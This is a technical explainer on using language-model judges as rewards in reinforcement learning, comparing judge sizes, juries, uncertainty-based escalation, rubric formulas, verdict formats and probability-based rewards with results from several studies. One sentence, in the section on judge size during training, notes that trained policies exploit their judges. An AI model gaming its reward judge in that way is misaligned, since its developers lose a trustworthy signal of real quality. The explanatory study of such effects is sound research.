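| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.730 (8B) | 0.798 (70B) | 0.790 (405B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 (1B) | 0.686 (12B) | 0.812 (27B) |
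| Qwen 2.5 | 0.532 (7B) | 0.753 (32B) | 0.785 (72B) |

Llama 3.1 came close to the human average of 0.801 at 70B and did no better with nearly six times as many parameters. Qwen 2.5 improved by 0.221 between 7B and 32B, but only 0.032 between 32B and 72B. When the judge only has to compare an answer with a reference, most of the gain from size therefore comes by about 30B to 70B. Very small judges do badly even at this task. Llama 3.2 had a kappa of 0.626 at 3B and 0.005 at 1B, the latter no better than chance.

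Judges of similar size can differ more than judges of different sizes. Among judges of 7B to 8B, kappa ranged from 0.532 for Qwen 2.5 to 0.730 for Llama 3.1, a gap nearly three times as large as Llama's gain from 8B to 70B. Judges of 70B to 78B differed less, from 0.756 to 0.811. A newer model can also nearly match a much larger, older one, as Qwen 3 4B reached 0.749, almost the same as Qwen 2.5 32B. But Qwen 3 14B scored only 0.705, and OpenAI's 20B open model (0.765) did slightly better than its 120B version (0.756).

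Han and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than the number of parameters. This is reasonable for judges above about 4B, but no judge with 3B parameters or fewer reached a kappa of 0.7. Total size is also an imperfect measure of how much computation a judge needs. Qwen 3 30B-A3B, which had a kappa of 0.780, uses only about 3B of its 30B parameters for each token, so it needs the memory of a 30B model but roughly the computation of a 3B one.

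### Questions that the small judge cannot solve

The gain from a larger judge doesn't level off as early when the judge has to work out which answer is right without a reference. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer on 6,766 pairs of answers with human preferences, and compared it with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving its verdict. Each had to choose the better answer in 11,943 pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a wrong answer may have the more attractive style. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

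| Subject | Fine-tuned 8B scorer | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Chat | 67.1% | 76.8% |
| Code | 54.2% | 87.8% |
| Maths | 59.5% | 95.7% |

The larger judge was barely more accurate on safety, where a reader can often recognise a bad answer without solving a problem. On maths and code, the small scorer was not much better than guessing. On the hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer, it was right only 44.9% of the time, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The two scorers differ in size, training and the use of reasoning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. A verified reference may also be a better use of money than a larger judge, because a judge that has the reference doesn't have to solve the question.

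Reasoning before the verdict probably helps for the same reason as size, because it gives the judge a chance to solve the problem. It can be unhelpful when there is nothing to solve. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked judges whether an answer contained the reference answer. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.627 with human labels, lower than that of three smaller models. Telling it not to overthink, and not to worry about whether the answer was actually true, raised its kappa to 0.725. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had been using its own background knowledge instead of comparing the two texts. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse, so developers need to test prompt wording separately for each judge.

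Even where reasoning makes a judge more accurate, it doesn't guarantee a better reward, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found.

### Small judges trained to judge

Fine-tuning can make a small model a much better judge of answers like those in its training data. Han and colleagues cite Prometheus, a 13B model trained on synthetic feedback, whose scores correlated with human ratings at 0.897 when it received a rubric written for the task. But the scores from its successor, Prometheus 2, agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings in the study by Miyaji and colleagues, so a judge that does well on one task may not do well on another.

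The 8B scorer that Xu and colleagues trained shows the saving more clearly. It outputs a number after one pass through the text, with no written reasoning. On the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preference judgments, it took 107 seconds on four GPUs and was right 87.3% of the time. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds and gave 92.3%. The scorer was about ten times as fast but five points less accurate. On RM-Bench, whose pairs are less like the training data, it was 20 points less accurate for the same saving in time. PrefBERT, a scorer that Li and colleagues trained for use as a reward, applies the same idea to an encoder-sized model.

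### Juries of small judges

Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a jury of three smaller ones from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judged the answer separately, and the most common verdict won. The study comes from Cohere, which makes Command R. These are the kappas with human labels on three sets of questions:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
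|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Jury of the last three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

At 2024 prices, the jury cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also expected it to be faster, because the three judges can run in parallel, but they didn't measure its speed.

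Most of the improvement over GPT-4 came from the choice of judges rather than the vote. The jury was only 0.014 ahead of its best member on Natural Questions and 0.004 ahead on TriviaQA, and it was slightly behind Haiku on HotpotQA. GPT-4 would also have been much closer to the jury with the better prompt. A developer who had tested the small judges first could have used Haiku alone and saved more.

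The vote did reduce favouritism towards particular models. Verga and colleagues measured how far each judge's accuracy score for a model differed from the score that people gave it. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the jury and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This matters when comparing models from several developers, but training involves grading only one policy, and a vote cannot correct errors that the jurors share.

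The price argument for a jury of small judges is stronger now than in 2024. Three judges at the price of Haiku 5.5 would cost $46 for the example run, about a thirteenth of what Opus 5.5 would cost. But the jury still costs three times as much as one small judge, the cheapest alternative, so voting has to improve the verdicts enough to justify the extra cost.

### Calling a strong judge only when uncertain

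A small scorer can also grade the easy cases and pass the rest to a strong judge. To make this work, Xu and colleagues needed a scorer that recognises unfamiliar answers. Theirs compares two answers to the same prompt and calculates an estimated reward difference, g, and an uncertainty, u:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features that the scorer computes from the pair, and Σ records how well the training data covered each combination of features. The value of u is close to 1 for a pair similar to the training data and rises as the pair becomes less familiar, with the constant λ setting how much it rises. If u is below a chosen threshold, the training program uses g/u as the reward difference. Otherwise it asks DeepSeek-R1 to pick a winner or declare a tie.

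This measure is designed to exclude the uncertainty that can arise when two answers are about equally good. In that case g is near zero, and a stronger judge has little to add. The money is better spent on unfamiliar pairs, because the strong judge may have learned something that the small scorer hasn't.

The scorer works with pairs because human preferences determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the preferences unchanged, so the uncertainty of a single score has no clear meaning. The optimiser needs only differences too. Xu and colleagues trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group of K:

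Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

They first tested the method on RewardBench, comparing it with a version that sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
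| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of cases to DeepSeek-R1 was as accurate as sending 42.5% at random, and took less than half the time. On the harder RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gave an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. The method therefore saves less on harder material, where the strong judge is more useful.

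The evidence from training is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat a baseline, the original policy scored 24.5%. Training with the small scorer alone raised this to 28.1%, and sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%. But sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave 26.5%, lower than with the small scorer alone. There is no obvious reason why a few better verdicts should make the policy worse, so runs probably vary by about as much as the reported gain from adding DeepSeek-R1. The study also had no run in which DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair, so it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the method captured.

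Sending 18.3% of pairs to the strong judge avoids more than four fifths of the calls needed to judge every pair. The reduction is smaller compared with scoring each answer separately, which takes eight calls for a group of eight. Such a group contains 28 pairs, so at the same rate the strong judge receives about five calls. That is only about a third fewer, and each call is longer because it contains two answers.

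The design also fails if the low-compute scorer gives wrong scores with high confidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a low-compute judge must detect when its scores may be wrong, and that language models report their own uncertainty unreliably. Xu and colleagues avoid asking the model how sure it is, but their measure still depends on how well the features represent unfamiliar inputs. Their paper appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, and is cited by *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later paper on accepting confident verdicts and escalating uncertain ones.

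### The size of the judge during training

Three preprints from 2026 compared policies trained with rewards from different judges, and none found that the largest judge was clearly the best.

*EvoLM* (2026) used Qwen 3 judges from 0.6B to 32B to train an 8B model that both answered questions and wrote the rubrics for grading them. Larger judges were far more accurate on RewardBench 2, where the 14B judge scored 67.6% and the 0.6B judge 22.1%. But the 8B model did best when trained with the 1.7B judge, averaging 69.3% across benchmarks. It averaged 67.9% with the 0.6B judge and between 66.5% and 69.0% with the judges larger than 1.7B. These differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. The paper suggests that larger judges can work with vague criteria, so training pushes the model less toward writing precise ones. That explanation would apply only when the model that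 writes the rubrics is being trained too.

*QUBRIC* (2026) compared judges using fixed rubrics. A policy trained with a 32B judge was about as good as those trained with a 235B judge or Claude Sonnet. The 235B judge wasted slightly fewer prompts because it produced fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed. Claude Sonnet rewarded longer answers, so the policy hit its token limit more often.

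*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a 1.7B judge with an 8B judge on science questions. The smaller judge was a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, while the larger one wrote out its verdicts, so the comparison changes the type of judge as well as its size. Training raised the policy's score, as graded by GPT-4o, from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge and to 0.594 with the larger one. Larger probes were also less useful as rewards than their accuracy suggested, possibly because so many of their scores were near the limit that little variation remained within each group of answers.

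All three studies used rubrics, which divide the grading into narrow questions that a small judge can often answer. Their results are therefore weak evidence about judges that must solve a maths problem without help. A larger judge may also be more useful in a long training run, because policies tend to exploit larger judges less.

### Spending on size where it changes the ranking

For GRPO, a larger judge is worth paying for only if it orders the answers within a group better, and a stronger model does not always do so. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a single-author draft, Yu (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite to judge descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. When they ranked the descriptions in a group, Flash ordered 65.7% of pairs correctly and Flash-Lite 64.3%. When they scored each description from 0 to 10, Flash's accuracy fell to 55.3% and Flash-Lite's to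 57.1%. Flash gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of its pairs tied, and each tie counted as half right. Switching from scores to rankings improved accuracy far more than switching to the stronger judge, and ranking takes only one call per group.

A developer can test both judges on the policy's own answers before training. With 100 prompts and eight answers each, 800 calls to Opus 5.5 cost $6.40 in the example above, and 800 calls to Haiku 5.5 cost 16 cents. If the judges put nearly all the pairs within each group in the same order, the small one is enough, even if its scores are consistently higher or lower. If they often disagree, people only need to label a sample of the disputed pairs, because the two judges are equally accurate on the rest:

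gain in accuracy = share of pairs disputed × (share of those the large judge gets right − share the small judge gets right)

Suppose the small and large judges disagree on 10% of pairs, and the large judge is right on 70% of those. Using the large judge then raises accuracy by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30), or four percentage points. It is worth calculating this separately for each type of question, because the large judge may be worth its price on maths problems without a reference answer but add nothing when a verified reference is available.

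The test answers have to come from the policy at the stage when the judge will grade them. Before training, Yu's judge chose correctly in 98% of pairs that differed in the requirement he wanted to teach, but in the first training runs every landing attempt ended in a crash. The early policy almost always crashed, and the descriptions given to the judge left out the speed of impact, so it could not tell a near-landing from a violent crash. A larger judge would have lacked the same information. With fuller descriptions, all five runs learned the requirement, although only 27% of the attempts landed.

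## Turning a judge's verdict into a reward

A judge replies in text, but the optimiser needs one number for each answer. The developer chooses whether the judge gives true-or-false verdicts or ratings, whether it explains a verdict before or after giving it, how many criteria it handles in one call, and whether it scores answers separately or compares them. These choices can matter as much as the choice of judge model.

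### The rubric formula

Suppose a rubric has several criteria, where criterion k has weight wₖ and the judge returns the verdict zₖ. Zhang and colleagues calculate the reward as:

r = Σₖ wₖ · 1[zₖ = true] / Σₖ max(wₖ, 0)

The term 1[zₖ = true] equals 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that meets every desirable criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so the judge must return "true" when the fault is present. A judge can easily reverse this and mark "fails to give accurate information" as true for an accurate answer, which wrongly lowers the answer's reward. The judge's prompt therefore includes worked examples of such criteria.

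If the judge gives ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, the rating divided by 10 replaces the 1 or 0. With true-or-false verdicts, the bare answer "Charles Darwin" and the Beagle answer both score 0.75 on the Darwin rubric. If a judge rates the Beagle answer's roundabout identification 7 out of 10, and identification is worth 3 of the 4 positive points, that answer scores 3 × 0.7 / 4 = 0.525, so the two no longer tie.

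### Why ties matter

Suppose that six of the eight answers in a GRPO group earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Of the group's 28 pairs, 15 (53.6%) are tied. The mean is 0.675 and the sample standard deviation is 0.282, so the advantages are 0.44 for each of the six, −0.27 for the seventh and −2.40 for the last. Training on this group still steers the policy away from the worst answer, but it reinforces the six tied answers equally, even if one is much better than the others.

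A judge that gives every answer the same score doesn't affect the ranking. If the reward is a test result plus a judge's score that is always 1, subtracting the group mean removes the score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Is Not Enough* that multiplying by a constant score has a similar effect. They trained one model to write reasoning about programming problems, while a second, fixed model wrote code from that reasoning. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by the reasoning's uplift, meaning how much more often the fixed model succeeded with the reasoning than without it.

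When Qwen 2.5 7B scored quality against a rubric, it gave the maximum of 1.0 to 573 of 600 logged samples. If the lower scores were scattered at random, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only maximum scores. In those groups, the answers' ranking would depend only on the test result and the uplift. The uplift also measures test success, because the success rate without reasoning is the same for every answer to a problem. The trained system solved 51.5% of the programming problems, about as many as one trained on test results alone (52.3%).

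A scorer trained to distinguish sound reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it raised the figure to 54.9%. But when the researchers left out the uplift and added this scorer's output to the test result, the system solved only 51.6%. So the scores have to vary, and the variation has to reflect something that helps with the task.

### How the judge-protocol study worked

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the choices by training policies with GRPO under different judge instructions. The policies were Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 3 1.7B, and the training judges were Qwen 2.5 3B and OpenAI's 20B open model. Each policy trained on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 science questions, each with its own rubric. It was then tested on held-out questions from the training collection and on a separate benchmark in the same subject (HealthBench for medicine, ResearchQA for science). OpenAI's 120B open model,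 which was not used in training, graded the test answers.

By default, the judge assessed one criterion per call, writing a critique and then a true-or-false verdict. The table shows how each change to this default affected test scores. There are eight comparisons per judge, covering four tests for each of two policies. "Higher" and "lower" count the comparisons in which the test score rose or fell by more than the larger of the two standard deviations over repeated runs.

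| Change from the default | Training judge | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 3B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 20B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Verdict before critique | 3B | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Verdict before critique | 20B | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Verdict without critique | 3B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Verdict without critique | 20B | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| All criteria in one call | 3B | 0 | 3 | 5 |
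| All criteria in one call | 20B | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Of the 64 differences, 40 are no larger than the normal variation between runs. This is a rough test, since averages over several runs are more certain than a single run, but it shows that some of the win counts below are weak evidence on their own. The comparisons are also not independent, because each trained policy contributes two test scores.

No person labelled any answers in this study. The gold labels for judge accuracy came from a majority vote of the 120B model, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the final grader also helped decide which verdicts counted as correct. The 20B judge is from the same model family as that grader, so some of its apparent advantage over the 3B judge may come from shared preferences rather than better answers.

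### True-or-false verdicts or ratings

Ratings produced the higher average test score in 7 of 8 comparisons with the 20B judge, but in just 3 of 8 with the 3B judge. The combined count of 10 in 16 is weak evidence that ratings work better, since a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. The result for the 20B judge is stronger evidence, but the average gain was only about 0.011 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1.

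The comparison also changed the order of the judge's output along with the scale. The rating prompt puts the score before the explanation, while the default true-or-false prompt puts the explanation first. The study's verdict-first true-or-false prompt is a fairer comparison. Against that version, ratings still lead in 7 of 8 comparisons with the 20B judge, but in none of the 8 with the 3B judge. A graded scale therefore seems to help only when the judge can use it well.

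Fewer ties probably explain part of the gain. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal in seven of them. Ratings also lowered the 20B judge's measured accuracy in all four of its settings, but a less accurate judge can train a better policy if its finer scores separate more answers in roughly the right order.

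However, the study measures accuracy differently for the two formats. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. For a rating, the study takes the average rating of the three larger models as correct and deducts 10% for each point of difference, so a 7 counts as 80% accurate when the average is 9. A judge that is consistently one point too strict therefore loses accuracy even if it ranks the answers perfectly, so the accuracy results don't show that the 20B judge ranked answers worse when it gave ratings.

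### Critique before or after the verdict

Asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best average in 12 of 16 comparisons, including two ties. Nearly all the benefit came from the 3B judge, for which this order was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons. With the 20B judge, it was best or tied in four of eight, and none of its gains over the default exceeded the variation between runs.

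Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match it. A judge that gives the verdict first can't be misled in this way. Its critique, written afterwards, can't affect the reward but can still be useful to a developer who reads it.

For the 3B judge, changing the order raised the average test score by 0.018, while switching to the 20B judge with the default prompt raised it by 0.011. The 3B judge with verdict-first prompts came within about 0.004 of the 20B judge with ratings. This comparison uses the best format for each judge, chosen after seeing the results, so both scores are biased upward. Still, trying another prompt takes much less compute than using a larger judge for a whole run.

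The results also show that counting ties is a poor way to choose a format. With the 3B judge, the verdict-first prompt produced more tied pairs than the default in all four settings, yet it trained better policies. When the 20B judge gave verdicts without critiques in one medical run, 38.8% of groups had eight equal rewards, compared with 6.2% under the default, but the test scores were almost the same. These tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting. Ties remove information from the reward, but a format with more ties can still be better if the distinctions it makes are more often correct.

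### One criterion at a time or all together

Judging all the criteria in one call takes fewer calls than judging each one separately. However, it gave a lower average in 10 of 16 comparisons, and 7 of those 10 differences were larger than the variation between runs. Five of those seven involved the 3B judge. In the other six comparisons, the single call gave a higher average, but always by less than the variation between runs.

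The 3B judge became more lenient when it had to assess the whole rubric at once. It marked more criteria as met at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle positions. In science, this made its rewards much less informative:

| Policy (science, 3B judge) | Tied pairs, separate calls | Tied pairs, one call | Uniform groups, separate calls | Uniform groups, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
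| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32.5% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 33.8% |

In a uniform group, all eight rewards are equal. For the 20B judge, the share of tied pairs never rose by more than seven percentage points, and its verdicts depended much less on a criterion's position. Using one call is therefore a reasonable way to cut costs with a capable judge. A small judge is already inexpensive, so the saving is less likely to be worth the loss of information.

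The study repeated the three comparisons with a 7B policy and a 7B judge. Ratings and verdict-first prompts each did better than the default on three of four tests, and single calls did better on two. But the verdict-first policy did much worse on the fourth test, scoring 0.498 compared with the default's 0.533. Each figure is the best score from any checkpoint, with no measure of variation, so these results add little evidence either way.

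### Scores or rankings

A developer can also skip scores and ask the judge which answers are better. Yu turns such comparisons into an advantage by averaging an answer's results against the other K − 1 members of its group:

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is +1 if answer i beats answer j, −1 if it loses, and 0 if they tie. The table applies this to the earlier group, assuming that the judge orders the answers exactly as their scores do:

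| Score of the answer | Advantage from scores | Advantage from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (six answers) | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | −0.27 | −0.71 |
| 0 | −2.40 | −1.00 |

With scores, training pushes the worst answer down nine times as hard as the second worst. With comparisons, it pushes only 1.4 times as hard, because comparisons record the order of the answers but not the size of the gap. This is an advantage if the judge's numbers are arbitrary, but a disadvantage if one answer is dangerously wrong and the other merely incomplete. A habit that makes answers slightly better nine times in ten and disastrous the tenth time can still win most comparisons.

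In Yu's test on simulated landings, Gemini 3.5 Flash was more accurate than the weaker Flash-Lite when ranking but less accurate when scoring, which Yu attributes to ties in half of Flash's score pairs. Ties explain much of the gap between Flash's scores and its rankings, because its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. But Flash-Lite's scores also tied 47% of pairs. Ties counted as half right, and without them Flash's scores were correct on about 61% of pairs and Flash-Lite's on about 63%. Most of the difference in accuracy between the two judges' scores therefore came from pairs that weren't tied.

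Both judges were about as accurate when comparing two descriptions at a time as when ranking a whole group, at 65% to 66%. No format did much better than chance when two landings were nearly equal, but comparisons were 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than scores when the landings clearly differed.

Errors in comparing nearly equal outcomes may not matter much. In a separate experiment, Yu trained landing policies on correct comparisons and on deliberately corrupted ones. Reversing about 25% of the comparisons at random cut the final return from 262 to 70. When the same share of errors fell mainly on close pairs, the return was 258. Overall accuracy can therefore understate a judge's value as a reward if the judge rarely misjudges large differences.

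The landing judges scored each description as a whole, while Zhang and colleagues' judges rated one criterion at a time. Adding up several ratings produces more distinct totals, so rankings may have less of an advantage over rubric scores than over single overall scores. No experiment here compares rankings with rubric scores on written answers using the same judge, so a developer would have to test both.

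### Probabilities as graded rewards

A true-or-false verdict hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each word, and the training program can use these as a graded score:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In a rubric, p can replace the 1 or 0 for each criterion. One call then gives the average reward the answer would get over many sampled verdicts, without the randomness of a single sample. The developer needs access to the probabilities, which not every hosted model provides. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdict's log-probability to divide the reward among the words of the answer according to their influence on the verdict.

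Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, compared the two kinds of reward using the same judge, a commercial typed decision model called Jev. They asked Jev for the probability that a response was harmful. One reward was 1 minus that probability. The other was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B twice with each reward, using groups of eight.

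With the true-or-false reward, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward. The remaining ties probably arose because the policy refused most of these requests in similar words. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the original policy complied with 28.7%. Training with the probability reward reduced this to 4.0% and 15.3% in two runs, and training with the true-or-false reward reduced it to 16.3% and 16.7%. Both probability runs did better than both true-or-false runs, but they differed from each other by more than 11 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

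Lee and colleagues also argue that true-or-false rewards give an oversized signal, because their standard deviation within a group was about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for probabilities. But the paper's version of GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. As with cosines, the division also magnifies small, possibly meaningless differences.

Probabilities can also be used to grade answers on a scale with more than two levels. The same researchers asked Jev for the probability of each helpfulness level from 0 to 4, multiplied each level by its probability and added up the results. Dividing the sum by 4 gives a score between 0 and 1. The preferred answer scored higher in 77% of 300 test pairs.

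### Checking that the probabilities mean something

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by probability and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average probability in bin b − actual share in bin b|

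Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers an average probability of 0.9, and people accept 80 of them. It gives another 100 answers an average of 0.6, and people accept 60. The error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. On 1,609 responses with human labels, Jev's error was 0.014, compared with 0.049 and 0.056 for two open safety classifiers.

If the error is large, the developer can fit a rising curve that converts the judge's probabilities to the observed shares, as Tacheny did for cosines. For a single yes-or-no question, this keeps the answers in the same order but changes the gaps between their rewards, and therefore their advantages. In a rubric, it can also change the order, because each total reward is the sum of several converted probabilities.

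Lee and colleagues didn't fit such a curve. They chose the wording of the question on development data, defined "true" and "false", and froze the question before training. They also set a confidence threshold for trusting the judge without consulting another, where confidence was the larger of p and 1 − p. They chose 0.93, the lowest threshold at which the judge was at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. For the next version of the judge, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two examples, so they kept 0.93 after checking that it still met the accuracy target.

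A low calibration error doesn't rule out confident mistakes, because it averages over all the answers in each bin. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in the human-labelled test, but never confidently flagged a harmless one. A developer therefore needs to check high-confidence errors separately, on both harmful and harmless responses, before using the probability as a reward.

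## Training on similarity or on a judge's scores

The direct way to compare two rewards is to train the same policy twice, changing only the reward. Few studies have done this for free-form answers, and their results conflict. In one, a policy trained on embedding similarity wrote better explanations than a policy trained on an LLM judge's scores. In another, training on embedding similarity left a 3B policy slightly worse and a 1.5B policy much worse, according to GPT-4. Differences in the quality of the reference answers probably explain much of the conflict.

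### Similarity to a tutor's explanation

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8B model to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. Tutors had written a step-by-step reference explanation for each question. The model first trained on textbooks and the tutors' explanations, then on 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per prompt.

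Each answer's reward was the sum of four terms. One measured how similar the explanation was to the tutor's, and the others rewarded choosing the right option, using the required tags, and including some reasoning before the answer. In separate runs, the researchers replaced the similarity term with a score from an LLM judge or with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order.

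The similarity term was an adjusted cosine:

R = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, m)]

Here g is the vector of the generated explanation, t is the vector of the tutor's explanation, and m is the average vector of a random sample of texts from the dataset. The reward subtracts cos(g, m) because any two explanations in the dataset tend to have a high cosine. GRPO would cancel out a constant, but cos(g, m) varies from answer to answer, so subtracting it can change their order. Suppose answer A has a cosine of 0.85 with the tutor's explanation and 0.80 with the average, while answer B has 0.82 and 0.70. The plain cosine puts A first, but the adjusted reward is 0.20 for A and 0.48 for B. A scores lower because more of its similarity to the tutor's explanation comes from what explanations in the dataset have in common.

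Multiplying by 4 spreads the reward over a range of roughly 0 to 1. GRPO would cancel this factor if similarity were the only reward, but here it determines how much similarity counts relative to the other terms. A correct option is still worth a full point, so similarity mainly affects the ranking of answers that chose the same option. This gives some protection because similarity scores tend not to reflect a wrong fact, but a mistake in the middle of an explanation could still go unpunished.

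For the evaluation, three language models compared anonymous pairs of explanations on logic, maths and physics questions. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If one policy's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate against it is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column of the table applies this formula to the similarity-trained policy's lead over each of the others.

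| Policy | Elo | Expected win rate of the similarity-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554.4 | – |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 | 52% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507.1 | 57% |
| Textbook training only | 1503.8 | 57% |
| Textbooks and explanations, no GRPO | 1484.7 | 60% |
| GRPO with an LLM judge | 1480.6 | 60% |
| Baseline | 1466.8 | 62% |

The 74-point lead over the judge-trained policy therefore means winning about six comparisons in ten. The choice of reward affected how good the explanations seemed to the graders, but hardly changed how often the policy chose the right option. Accuracy was 0.581 with similarity and 0.580 with either ROUGE-L or the judge, compared with 0.465 for the baseline.

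Surprisingly, the judge-trained policy rated no higher than the one trained without GRPO, and its ratings varied more between runs. This suggests a problem with the judge or with how the researchers used its scores. They name the three models that graded the finished policies, but they don't name the judge that supplied the training reward or give its prompt or scale. If that judge gave most answers the same score, the other three terms would have determined nearly all the advantages. The experiment is good evidence that an adjusted cosine can be a useful reward alongside a check on correctness, but it gives little reason to think similarity is better than a capable judge, especially since it covers only one exam and no people rated the explanations.

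### A small scorer trained on quality ratings

Li and colleagues trained policies on four different rewards, one at a time, with no separate term for correctness. One of the rewards was their own scorer, PrefBERT, an encoder with only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer together as one text and outputs a number between 0 and 1, instead of computing a cosine. This lets it match words in the answer against words in the reference before scoring, which an encoder that embeds each text separately can't do. PrefBERT doesn't see the question.

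The researchers trained PrefBERT on about 19,000 pairs of texts with quality ratings from 1 to 5. They converted each rating s to (s − 1)/4, so that a 4 became 0.75, and trained the encoder to minimise the squared difference between this number and its output. A language model probably produced many of the ratings, although the researchers describe them as human, because part of the data comes from the Prometheus project, which trained its judge on synthetic feedback.

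The other three rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which matches the embeddings of individual words) and a 3B reward model. The reward model was trained on 80,000 human or synthetic preferences and scores an answer without a reference answer. It is the closest thing in the study to an LLM judge, but it outputs a number directly instead of following a grading prompt.

The policies were Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5B and 3B parameters. They trained on about 29,500 prompts from three collections: questions and answers from a Reddit forum, instructions with answers by an older OpenAI model, and writing tasks based on web documents and similar texts. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5, and four of the study's authors rated a smaller sample without knowing which model had written which answer. These are the results for the 3B policy:

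| Training | Grade from GPT-4 | Rating from people | Words per answer | Answers with structured formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| GRPO with the reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Supervised training on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |

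The 1.5B policy's scores changed more. GPT-4 gave it 3.21 before training. That score rose to 3.74 after training with PrefBERT and 3.79 with the reward model, but fell to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. People did not rate the 1.5B policies.

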